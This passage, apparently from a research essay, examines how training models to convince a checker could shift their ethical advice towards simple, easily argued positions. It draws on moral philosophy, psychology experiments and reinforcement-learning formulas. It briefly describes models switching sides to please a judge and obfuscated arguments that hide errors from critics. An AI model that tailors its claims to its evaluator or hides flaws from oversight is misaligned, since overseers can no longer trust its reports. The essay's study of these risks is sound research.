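McDowell answers with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil told to keep adding 2 writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008. The numbers up to 1,000 fit both our understanding of the instruction and the pupil's, and so does the pupil's remark "I'm adding 2 each time". Stating the rule therefore doesn't guarantee that people will apply it the same way. We apply it the same way because we share a sense of what is similar to what. McDowell concludes that if arithmetic can depend on this shared sense and still have right answers, so can ethics.

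McDowell applies this to disputes in which the arguments run out and one person says, "You simply aren't seeing it." He thinks there can be something to see even if the speaker couldn't, even in principle, spell out a formula that settles the matter. Many philosophers would deny this. He thinks argument can still help, because a skilful description of the case may bring the other person round, though it can't compel agreement as a proof does. A model could write such descriptions, and a verifier could find them convincing. But an equally skilful description could make someone see the case wrongly, and there may be no faulty step to find.

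The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument from Wittgenstein would apply wherever people use concepts, not only in ethics, so it might pose little threat to traditional moral theory. It poses little threat to prover-verifier training for the same reason. That training works on arithmetic even if arithmetic rests on a shared sense of similarity, because people who can add hardly ever disagree about how to apply addition to new cases. Unstated judgment becomes a problem for the training when people don't share it, or when the checker has worse judgment than the person being checked.

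### Dancy on reasons that change direction

Jonathan Dancy thinks that Ross conceded too much to principles. Ross held that a promise always counts at least somewhat in favour of keeping it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, Dancy argues that no consideration has to count the same way every time:

1. Reasons for belief can reverse. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you think you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue.
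2. Ordinary reasons for action can reverse too. That an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but for someone protesting against an intrusive law it may be a reason to do it.
3. Nobody can say with confidence which reasons are moral ones, so it would be odd if moral reasons followed a logic of their own.
4. So a moral consideration can count in favour of one act, count against another and make no difference to a third.

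Dancy calls this the holism of reasons. In the drug example, the red appearance now supports the opposite belief, so it isn't just a weak reason outweighed by stronger ones. Dancy also gives moral examples. If you have promised not to keep your next three promises, it is unclear what reason the next promise gives you. Wiping a torturer's brow may be considerate, but that hardly makes the act better.

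A generalist can try to repair the principle by adding exceptions. Perhaps a promise counts only if the promised act isn't immoral and nobody forced you to make the promise. Dancy says this list has no obvious end. He also denies that the additions are part of the reason. He calls the fact that nobody forced you an enabling condition, which allows the promise to count but isn't itself a reason to keep it.

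Generalists have a good reply, which is that how a reason counts can vary according to a rule. On one reading of Kant, a single sentence covers all the variation: the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise counts for nothing. Roger Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, adds that Dancy's examples involve reasons that aren't ultimate. Illegality, for instance, plausibly matters because of something else, such as harm or unfairness. Crisp finds it hard to deny that some considerations always count the same way, for example, that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act.

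Dancy's argument therefore seems stronger against short lists of principles than against principles in general. That still matters for legibility training, because every exception makes a position longer and harder to check.

### Whether a finite mind must follow a pattern

Suppose you learn that somebody broke a promise, and you judge that this was wrong. Then you learn that breaking it was the only way to save a life, so you decide it was right. Later still, you find out that many more people died as a result, and you return to your first verdict. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith use this example in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) to show how moral verdicts depend on descriptive information. They are the best-known defenders of an argument against the stronger forms of particularism:

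1. People learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to cases they have never met.
2. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some way that we could describe without moral words.
3. If right acts had no descriptive pattern in common, a limited number of examples couldn't teach anyone which new acts to call right.
4. So there is a pattern, and a person who judges consistently is following it.

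McDowell thinks a hidden formula would make learning more mysterious, because the pupil would have to guess the whole formula from a few examples. He prefers to say that people have enough in common for this kind of teaching to change what they notice and find similar. A generalist can accept all of that. Human nature is finite too, and McDowell allows that a physiological mechanism might help explain why people go on as they do. The dispute continues, and *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2013) gives a limited defence of the view that right acts have no natural feature in common.

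If the generalist argument works, some finite description would reproduce a consistent judge's verdicts, but it might still be useless as a justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides generally refuse to count a giant list matching descriptions to verdicts as a moral principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. A complete wiring diagram of Ross's brain would have the same faults.

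We therefore think the argument shows, at most, that judgment like Ross's is too long to state, not that it is impossible to state. The difference matters little to a checker who has only an afternoon, but it gives researchers some reason to look for parts of the pattern that they could write down, as they did with the nurses. Finding a pattern in the judge's judgments would not settle whether moral truth is itself systematic.

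### Regular cues and feedback

None of this shows that anybody should trust such judgments. A person can follow a pattern faithfully and be wrong every time.

Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein had studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition but agreed on most points. They treat skilled intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. Developing this skill requires an environment with regular, valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them, which normally includes good feedback.

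An experienced fire commander has both regular cues and practice, because buildings usually give some warning before they collapse and the commander has seen many fires. A stock trader lacks regular cues, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. Long-range political forecasting seems to be just as hard. In Philip Tetlock's research, highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers.

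Feeling certain of a judgment is poor evidence that it is correct. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he knew each one. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but the feeling persisted.

Philosophers probably meet the two conditions in some of their work. A logician who makes an invalid inference can expect a colleague to find the mistake and prove it. Moral verdicts don't get this kind of feedback. Even if everyone learned of the deathbed promise, nothing that happened afterwards would show whether keeping it had been right. The argument about finite minds suggests that moral judgments follow regular cues, but not that those cues indicate moral truth.

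Agreement among philosophers may be unreliable feedback on their judgments, because teaching can produce it. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true. Philosophy teachers who show students which reactions to a case are sensible, and then take the students' agreement as confirmation, may be making a similar mistake. But if shared practice partly fixes what moral words mean, correction by competent speakers is real feedback on whether to call something cruel, though it would tell us less about whether a promise outweighs a benefit.

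People get better feedback in everyday moral life than in moral theory. The woman who skips the party will probably find out whether her visit comforted her friend. After many such visits she may be very good at predicting what comforts people, but she will still have to decide when comfort matters most.

Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg that is awkward for anyone who wants to defend tacit judgment. In the study, 29 clinicians used scores on 11 personality scales to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a simple formula for each clinician that imitated how that person weighted the scores. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each formula used no information that its clinician lacked, but it always gave the same answer for the same scores.

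Somebody could build a similar formula for Ross by collecting his verdicts on hundreds of cases and fitting a weight to each of his duties. The formula would be consistent, but nobody could tell whether it had removed Ross's mistakes or the exceptions he was right to make, because ethics has nothing like the independent diagnoses Goldberg used to check his formula.

### Order effects among philosophers

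Researchers can test moral judgment without knowing the correct verdicts by changing the order in which people read two cases. If the verdicts change too, something irrelevant is probably influencing them.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which professional philosophers see moral cases affects their judgments. In one case, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless you divert it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, Push, you can save the five only by pushing someone into its path. Many people think diverting the boxcar is acceptable and pushing the person is not. The order of the cases affected philosophers' answers about as much as other people's.

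*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* followed this up with 497 respondents with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated Switch and one other case on a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). For half of them, the other case was Push, and for the rest it was Drop, in which you pull a lever to drop someone into the boxcar's path. Half of all respondents had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to think about arguments on both sides and about other versions of the case.

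Diverting the boxcar (Switch) scored an average of 3.2 when people read that case first and 4.2 when they read it second. When Switch came before Push, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 45% when Push came first. The order effect was not detectably smaller among philosophers than among other participants. Reflection made no detectable difference to the effect either, although people in the reflection group took about twice as long to answer. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated Switch and the other case equally in one order and 56% in the other. This shift was larger than among the remaining philosophers, but the difference could be due to chance.

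Schwitzgebel and Cushman also varied the wording of a choice between two programmes for fighting a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. They did the same with a similar choice about a nuclear accident. When the options were stated in terms of deaths, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32% when equivalent options were stated in terms of lives saved.

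Relying on principles instead may not avoid this problem, because the order of the cases may also affect which principles people endorse. In the first study, philosophers also said whether they accepted the doctrine of double effect, on which killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of those who had read Switch first said it was worse, against 46% of those who had read Push first. He suspects that some philosophers had picked a principle to fit verdicts they had already given. The follow-up did not reproduce this result, with 59% saying it was worse when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, so we wouldn't put much weight on the original finding.

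Nearly all the earlier experiments tested people without philosophical training. Philosophers who trust intuitions replied that the results might not apply to experts, and that critics had the burden of showing that they did, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich point out that this defence works only if philosophers' intuitions are both different from other people's and better. Researchers tested for an improvement in the order experiments and didn't find one.

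Defenders still have some replies. Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their own results, and say they wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the most influential work on the trolley problem, to change her verdicts with the order of the cases. But they have no evidence of a level of expertise at which the effect shrinks. When a reader complained that trolley cases are too contrived for anyone to expect consistent answers, Schwitzgebel didn't entirely disagree. Another reader, a particularist, objected that drawing a principle from one's verdicts on cases is how ethics ought to be done. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem is verdicts that depend on something the philosophers themselves would reject as a reason.

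The order of the cases seems to affect some judgments much more than others. The average rating of pushing someone moved only from 5.5 to 5.2, and even when Push came first, more than half of the respondents rated it as worse than Switch.

### How good tacit judgment has to be

The worry about legibility training requires only that some tacit judgments be more reliable than the best written argument available on the same question, not that tacit judgment be infallible. Suppose a careful person's verdict conflicts with the best written argument on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person is right on 55 of them. An AI trained to side with the argument every time would get 45 right, so its advice would be worse than if it had sided with the person.

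If the person were right on only 45, the same training would improve the advice. This is more likely for judgments that are subject to order effects. Goldberg's study of clinicians suggests that defenders of tacit judgment should compare it with a rule built from the judge's own verdicts, as well as with published arguments.

But written arguments in ethics often depend on tacit judgment too. The utilitarian calculation about the deathbed promise is easy to check once you accept that only the amount of good matters. People decide whether to accept that premise partly by judging cases like this one. If those judgments are unreliable, the premise loses some of its support, and so does the conclusion of the calculation.

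## How rewarding good arguments could change which position wins

Suppose a developer trains a model on questions like the one about the deathbed promise, and rewards it only for how convincing a checker finds its arguments. The model may take either side. Before training, 70% of its answers favor pluralism, Ross's view that several basic duties count, and 30% favor utilitarianism. The checker scores the best pluralist argument 0.6 out of 1 and the best utilitarian argument 0.8. We can use these illustrative numbers to work out how far the model's advice would move.

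### The selection formula

Developers rarely let a model pursue reward without limit. They usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift away from those of the starting model, so that it doesn't lose abilities it already had. Kirchner and colleagues used a small penalty of this kind in all their training. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, you take the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, and average this over the answers the trained model gives. A number called β (beta) sets how much drift costs, and the training maximises:

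average score − β × drift

The best possible mix of answers has a known form. If π₀(y) is the starting probability of an answer y and R(y) is its score, the probability after training is:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means that you scale the results to add up to 1. Physicists know the resulting distribution as the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

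With β = 0.1, pluralism gets a weight of 0.7 × e⁶, or about 282, and utilitarianism gets 0.3 × e⁸, or about 894, so utilitarianism rises from 30% of the answers to about 76%. With β = 1, the same scores raise it only to about 34%.

The model stops at 76% because, at β = 0.1, that mix gives the highest average reward after the penalty, about 0.71. Keeping its original mix would average 0.66 with no penalty. Always arguing for utilitarianism would score 0.80, but a penalty of 0.12 would reduce that to 0.68. At the best mix, the model can't gain by moving a little probability from one position to the other, so R(y) − β × ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for both. Here it is 0.707 for each. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the general formula from this condition.

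The formula takes account of an argument's score and nothing else about it. Even if both arguments were valid and contained no false statements, the model would still go from usually recommending that you keep the promise to usually recommending that you break it.

Training multiplies the odds of utilitarianism against pluralism by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. With a gap of 0.2 and a β of 0.1, the odds are multiplied by e², or about 7.4. A gap of 0.085 would be enough to make the two positions equally likely. Real training often stops before it reaches the mix given by the formula, so the actual shift could be smaller.

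### Small penalties and repeated rounds

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) explain in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* why trained models so often lose variety. Differences in reward become exponential differences in probability, so when β is 0.001, a model effectively has one answer left. A β of 0.1 doesn't look unusually low, although values of β are comparable only when the rewards are on the same scale. In experiments on mathematics, *PrAg-PO* (2026) describes 0.04 as substantially larger than its own setting, and *ARMOR* (2026) uses 1.0 as a stress test. At 0.04, utilitarianism would rise to 98%.

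A developer could protect the model's philosophical views by raising β, but a model held tightly to its old answers would probably not become much better at arguing. In the *PrAg-PO* experiments, a stronger penalty delayed the collapse but kept the model too close to its starting point to perform well.

Small shifts can also add up. In the plan from Bentham's Bulldog, each generation of AIs grades the next. Suppose every round uses β = 1, each new model starts from the previous one, and the scores stay the same. The first round moves utilitarianism from 30% to 34%, which might go unnoticed. Ten rounds take it to 76%, the same as a single round at β = 0.1.

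Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several models and trusting them where they converge. Their agreement would be weak evidence if all the graders favored the same kind of argument. With β = 0.04 and the same gap in scores, models that start out giving utilitarian answers 10%, 30% and 50% of the time would all give them at least 94% of the time after training. He also recommends looking for agreement between models trained by very different methods, which would be better evidence.

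All this assumes that a model will change sides to suit its judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found that models tend to do this even without further training. They recorded which side each of four models took on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, and kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the question was reworded. They then told each model about a judge whose outlook conflicted with its answer, and asked which side it would prefer to defend. For example, a model that had put doing one's duty ahead of retribution was told about a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes. Because the models were following the judge's opinions and not looking for the side with the tidier argument, the experiment suggests that a model's position is easy to move, but not that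 it moves towards simple positions.

### How much of the shift the evidence justifies

A shift towards utilitarianism isn't necessarily a mistake, since a convincing argument is normally some reason to believe its conclusion. The strength of that reason depends on how often people would find an equally convincing argument if the position were false.

Suppose people can find a convincing argument for the simple view 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false. Finding one then multiplies the odds that the view is true by 90/60, or 1.5. Suppose the figures for the judgment-based view are 40% and 10%. Convincing arguments for this view are rarer, but finding one multiplies its odds by 4. Similarly, praise from a friend who likes nearly every restaurant is weaker evidence that a restaurant is good than praise from a friend who likes very few.

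These figures are also illustrative. We can combine them if we assume that exactly one of the two views is true and that 30% was a reasonable starting probability for the simple one. We also need to assume that, whichever view is true, finding an argument for one doesn't change the chance of finding an argument for the other.

| Convincing arguments found | Odds of the simple view multiplied by | Its probability, starting from 30% |
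|---|---|---|
| For both views | 0.375 | 14% |
| For the simple view only | 2.25 | 49% |
| For the judgment-based view only | 0.0625 | 3% |
| For neither | 0.375 | 14% |

If the arguments that scored 0.8 and 0.6 both count as convincing, the evidence lowers the probability of utilitarianism from 30% to 14%. Training at β = 0.1 nevertheless makes the model recommend utilitarianism 76% of the time. Even if only the utilitarian argument were convincing, the evidence would justify a probability of about 50%.

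Articulation bias can now be defined more exactly as the factor by which training multiplies a position's odds, divided by the factor that the evidence justifies. With convincing arguments on both sides, this is 7.4 divided by 0.375, or about 20 in favour of utilitarianism. A result of 1 would mean no bias, while a result below 1 would mean that training had left the simple position with lower odds than the evidence justified, as could happen if convincing arguments for false simple views were rare.

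A checker that scores only the quality of arguments misses this, because reading the arguments more carefully wouldn't reveal the 60% and 10% figures. Someone has to test how good a case a skilled writer can make for a false position. In arithmetic, the sneaky prover does this, but in ethics nobody knows which side is arguing for the false position.

### Why a checker might prefer the simple position

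The example assumes that the utilitarian argument scores higher. It might do so partly because a short derivation is easy to follow to the end. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The seductions of clarity* that people use the feeling of clarity as a signal that they have thought about something enough. This usually works because the feeling tends to come with real understanding, which makes it easier to classify cases, explain them and tell other people about them. But a mistaken system of thought can make these things feel easy too. Nguyen's examples are conspiracy theories, which offer a ready explanation for every event, and official measures like the Human Development Index, which sums up a country's quality of life in one number. The comparison of 1,000 units of good with 1,001 has some of the same appeal.

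Nguyen points out that manipulators can more easily produce a feeling of clarity because they don't have to be accurate. A model rewarded only for being convincing doesn't have to be accurate either, even if nobody intends to manipulate anyone. Nguyen presents this account as a plausible hypothesis that would explain many observations. A checker who knew about it could make a habit of re-examining whatever seemed clearest.

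A simple position also gives the checker fewer steps to doubt. If a checker accepts each premise with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, an argument with three premises is accepted 73% of the time and one with ten premises 35%. This preference is partly fair, because an argument that needs more premises can go wrong in more places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Aristotle as saying that a demonstration from fewer postulates is better, other things being equal.

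But Ross's duties don't depend on one another, so you can reject his duty of self-improvement and still accept his verdict on the deathbed promise. A checker who took off marks for every doubtful claim would still penalise him for including that duty. Counting premises also makes the utilitarian's commitments look smaller than they are. "Only the amount of good matters" is one premise, but accepting it means denying that promises, past wrongs or favours received have any weight of their own. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a "razor of silence", which leaves out a claim you don't need, from a "razor of denial", which rejects the claim as false. John Stuart Mill's defence of simplicity supports only the razor of silence, but the utilitarian needs the razor of denial.

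Simple positions may also gain because checkers hold appeals to intuition to a higher standard than derivations. Suppose half the checkers share Ross's reaction to the deathbed case and score his argument 0.9, while the other half don't and score it 0.3, for an average of 0.6. If they can all follow the utilitarian's calculation and score it 0.8, utilitarianism gets the higher score, even though its main premise also rests on intuition. The checkers notice Ross's appeal to intuition because he makes it openly at the end of his argument, where a proof would have its conclusion.

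Cooper and colleagues ran into this problem when they rated arguments. They tried to allow for what other people would find intuitive, but their ratings of appeals to intuition still partly followed their own intuitions. One text argues that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique replies that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody, and the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this principle intuitive, so the critique looks fairly strong at first. Philosophers have also published technical objections to the principle, including that people who follow it can be led to accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. The raters weren't sure how far to mark the critique down for objections that appeared in neither text, and they didn't always agree. If they had counted every such objection, an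 intuitive view would have lost marks because its opponents had written more.

In the same project, however, raters agreed closely after discussion on how strong a critique was, even when they disagreed about whether its conclusion was true. Differing intuitions also caused much less disagreement than differing interpretations of the texts. Careful graders can apparently keep this effect small, at least when they have hours to talk to each other.

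Finally, the text the model originally learned from affects the starting probability as well as the score. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when two answers earn the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, even if β is lowered. Bentham's Bulldog allows that the ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian. If graders gave the two equal scores, the model would keep favouring whichever view its original training text had led it to favour.

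The model also has more chances to find an exceptional argument for a position with many written defences, and exceptional arguments affect the outcome more than typical ones. Suppose half the arguments for one position score 0.4 and half score 0.8, while the arguments for its rival all score 0.6. Both positions average 0.6, but at β = 0.1 training multiplies the odds of the first position by almost 4.

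It isn't obvious which side this helps in ethics. Philosophers have written a great deal for and against utilitarianism, but novels, letters and advice columns are full of moral verdicts that don't appeal to any theory. Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from their training data. If so, the model's 70% for pluralism may include a good deal of tacit judgment that it can't defend. Such judgment enters the selection formula only through the starting probability, which matters less as β falls.

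GX-Chen and colleagues propose countering the loss of variety by raising the reward for good answers that the starting model rarely gives, until all the good answers are equally likely. In the example, this would split the answers evenly between pluralism and utilitarianism. That would stop a small lead in the scores from deciding every answer, but it would also discard whatever the model had correctly learned.

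### Counterexamples and hedged positions

So far the checker has judged only how well an argument supports a position. If it also judges whether the position survives criticism, simplicity can be a disadvantage. Socrates refuted a simple definition of justice with one counterexample, a friend who has gone mad and wants his weapons back. Act utilitarianism gives a verdict on every case anyone can describe, so a critic can search for a case where the verdict looks terrible, which is how the deathbed promise was found.

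It is much harder to do the same to Ross, because his theory gives no overall verdict until somebody has weighed the duties. If the result looks wrong, his defender can say that the person weighed them badly. A checker that rewarded positions for surviving criticism might therefore favour those that are hedged or take the form of a list. We think this is a serious objection to the claim that legibility training must favour simple views, because a sensible developer would want critics involved.

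The effect could count against simple theories that are true. In *Heuristics*, the philosopher Timothy Williamson (2023) argues that many apparent counterexamples in philosophy come from heuristics, rules of thumb that are quick and usually reliable. Suppose you read that Mary was in London when a man whistled at her, and that she took a step towards him and slapped him. You will assume that she was still in London when she slapped him, because you rely on the rule that small changes don't matter. That rule almost always works, although one step can occasionally take someone out of London. If you apply the same rule to each hair a person loses, you will conclude that nobody ever goes bald. Williamson warns that philosophers who treat the results of such rules as data may reject true theories.

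A few mistaken reactions can make a true theory look false. If critics test a true theory on 20 cases, and each reaction has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 64% chance that at least one case will look like a counterexample. Its defenders could add an exception for each of these cases, but then the theory would fit the critics' mistakes as well as the truth. Statisticians call this overfitting, a word Williamson uses in the title of the book that contains the chapter.

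Some of the disadvantage is fair, because simpler theories are often less probable than more complex ones, a point the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes to Karl Popper. To judge whether a checker is biased against simple theories, we also have to consider how strongly surviving its tests supports a theory. The true theory above survives all 20 tests 36% of the time. Suppose a false one looks wrong in 20% of cases, and so survives only about 1% of the time. Survival then multiplies the simple theory's odds by about 31. A hedged theory might survive 95% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false, which multiplies its odds by only 1.06. A checker that rewarded only survival would reward the hedged theory far more often, even though its survival is very weak evidence that it is true.

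Hedged positions can do well even without critics, because a writer can fit them to the audience. Williamson says that when he weighs pros and cons to reach a decision, he is very aware of how easily he could manipulate the process to favour what he already prefers. A model could do the same with Ross's list of duties, giving the promise more weight when writing for one checker and less when writing for another.

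### Three ways to reward an argument

Which kind of position gains therefore depends on what the developer rewards.

| Protocol | What earns the reward | Position it probably favours | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for support | The judge accepts the case for a position | Short and articulable | There are few steps to doubt, and nobody presents counterexamples |
| Reward for surviving critics | The judge still accepts the position after a critic attacks it | Hedged or list-like | One counterexample can sink a bold theory |
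| Two-sided debate | The judge prefers the position to a rival | Whichever the judge already finds plausible | Opponents can attack both boldness and vagueness |

The entries about which positions gain are predictions with little direct evidence behind them. Researchers have mostly compared these protocols on questions with known answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that on code and logic, adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) avoided subjective questions because an experiment could show that debate had changed what judges believed, but this wouldn't necessarily mean that their judgment had improved.

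The details of a protocol could matter as much as its general type. In the mathematics experiments by Kenton and colleagues, limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer stopped the critic from winning by being verbose, but the team says it also kept critics from making sufficiently nuanced arguments. In ethics, a similar limit would suit counterexamples, because a critic can describe a case about a secret promise to a dying friend in 50 words. Explaining why people's reaction to the case might be mistaken usually takes longer.

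Kenton and colleagues also tried letting the solver reply to the critic, and found that the extra round made up for a weaker judge. A utilitarian could use such a reply to argue that our horror at breaking the promise comes from a habit that serves us well in ordinary life. Allowing replies should therefore offset some of the disadvantage that critics create for bold theories.

Critics can also miss flaws in positions that are long and complicated. Cooper and colleagues mention the problem of obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that nobody can locate. They think this problem is at least as relevant in philosophy as elsewhere, and it is partly why they rate critiques for clarity. A developer who rewarded a model when its position survived criticism would need a similar clarity rating, or the model could protect a position by making it hard to follow.

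In a two-sided debate, an opponent can attack a position for being vague. The utilitarian can repeat Rawls's complaint that a theory like Ross's is only half a conception. This isn't a counterexample, so a critic who only looked for wrong verdicts might never raise it. Ross's side can still use the deathbed promise as a counterexample to utilitarianism. These objections favor opposite sides and might roughly cancel out, but there is no guarantee that they would.

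Carro and colleagues ran debates of this kind on their 145 questions. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words, which probably helps positions that can be stated that briefly. In one version, both debaters wrote their turns at the same time, and each argued for one answer and then the other. The team chose this design because some positions may be "intrinsically easier to defend". It makes the comparison between models fairer, but a developer who trained a model to choose its own side would not have this correction. When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured whoever spoke second.

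The models won more often when they defended the answer they had originally given, possibly because the judge, a language model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, had learned similar views from similar text. But when a version of GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same debater on the same question, it tended to rate the argument against the debater's original answer as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. If both results held up in training, rewarding wins would push these models towards their original views, while rewarding the quality of their arguments would push them away. The two results might differ only because the judges were different.

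## What happens to people's judgments when they must give reasons

A model trained to convince a checker moves towards whichever position the checker scores higher. Writing down their reasons can change people's preferences even without a checker. In some experiments, psychologists could tell whether the change was for the worse by comparing it with a benchmark, such as an expert ranking or how people felt about their choice a few weeks later.

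### Jams and university courses

In the best known of these experiments, Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' opinions of strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The students tasted five jams that differed a good deal in quality. Experts had ranked them 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 45th, according to Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel, who describe the procedure for teaching purposes. Half the students then wrote why they liked or disliked each jam, while the rest wrote why they had chosen their degree subject. An experimenter threw these pages away, and everyone rated the jams anonymously.

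The students who had written about their degrees agreed fairly well with the experts, with a correlation of 0.55 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none), according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. The correlation was only 0.11 for students who had given reasons for their tastes. Wilson and Schooler argue that analysing your reasons can draw your attention to the wrong criteria. A student might mention that a jam is chunky because that is easy to say, and then rate it as if chunkiness were what mattered.

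The result has other possible explanations. Most of the students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so their memories of the jams may have blurred. Five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after each jam, and they agreed more closely with the experts. But as The MIT Press Reader notes, five is too few to support a firm conclusion. Students may also have matched their ratings to their reasons to look consistent. Throwing away the reasons and collecting the ratings anonymously should have reduced that pressure, but people also like to seem consistent to themselves.

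In a second experiment, 243 students considered which university courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion, which here meant ratings from students who had evaluated the courses. So did a second group, who instead rated every course on every attribute. Wilson and Schooler think this group did worse for a different reason, namely that rating many attributes made the courses look more alike. A developer who asks graders to mark arguments against a long list of criteria might run into the same problem.

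### Choosing a poster

Someone who likes a jam that experts dislike isn't obviously mistaken, so Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, two captioned photographs of cats, and a cartoon of animals in a hot air balloon. Half the women wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster. All of them then rated the posters and chose one to keep, which they had not expected.

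Of the women who gave no reasons, 95% took one of the paintings, compared with 64% of the women who gave reasons. On the day, both groups liked their chosen posters equally. About 25 days later, a caller asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied, by about half a standard deviation.

The written reasons help explain the result. On average, the women gave 1.95 reasons for liking each humorous poster and 0.92 for disliking it. For each painting, they gave 1.59 reasons for liking it and 1.20 for disliking it. Someone who counted reasons would therefore have preferred the humorous posters, although the women who hadn't analysed their preferences overwhelmingly chose the paintings. The attitude implied by a woman's reasons also correlated strongly with her later ratings, at 0.93 on average.

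We think this is the closest human parallel to articulation bias, because the humorous posters gained from being easy to praise, and the gain didn't last. But the sample was small, and most of the women who gave reasons still took a painting. Wilson and colleagues also couldn't establish that choosing a humorous poster caused the regret, because only one woman in the comparison group chose one.

Giving reasons seemed to most affect people who knew little about the subject. Among women who had taken few art courses, it lowered the average rating of the paintings from 7.4 to 5.6 out of 9 and raised that of the humorous posters from 3.6 to 6.1. The effect was much smaller among women who had taken more courses, although the difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Wilson and two colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with political attitudes, which are closer to philosophical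 views than preferences about posters are. Analysing their reasons changed the attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not those of knowledgeable people.

### Describing a face

Kirchner and colleagues gave face recognition as an example of an ability that doesn't suit their method. Describing a face in words may even make it harder to recognise. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery and asked some of them to describe the robber. Those people were then about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than people who had listed American states and their capitals. In another experiment, the difference was 22 points.

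Later studies found smaller effects, so Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014), in their *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the work in 31 laboratories with Schooler's help. Participants watched a 44-second video of a robbery, spent five minutes either describing the robber or listing countries and capitals, did a crossword for 20 minutes, and then tried to identify the robber from eight faces. Describing the robber reduced correct identifications by only 4 percentage points.

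Before those results were in, one laboratory noticed that the tasks were in the wrong order. In the original experiment, people did the other task first and described the robber just before the line-up. When 22 of the laboratories used this order, describing him reduced correct identifications by 16 points, and every laboratory found an effect in the same direction. As far as we know, nobody has repeated the jam or poster experiments on anything like this scale.

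The replication shows that the effect is real, but not that describing the robber damages the memory of him. When people who had described the robber got the answer wrong, they were more likely than the others to say that he wasn't there, and less likely to pick an innocent person. Perhaps writing a description just made them more cautious. The robber was always in the line-up, so caution could only lower their score. Alogna and colleagues recommend further studies that also use line-ups without the robber, where caution would help.

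### Three principles of harm

Unlike these experiments, *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006) is about ethics. It examines whether people can state the moral principles they follow. Earlier research on moral development had largely assumed that people judge by the principles they cite when asked. Cushman and his co-authors first identified which principles people's judgments fitted, and only then asked for an explanation.

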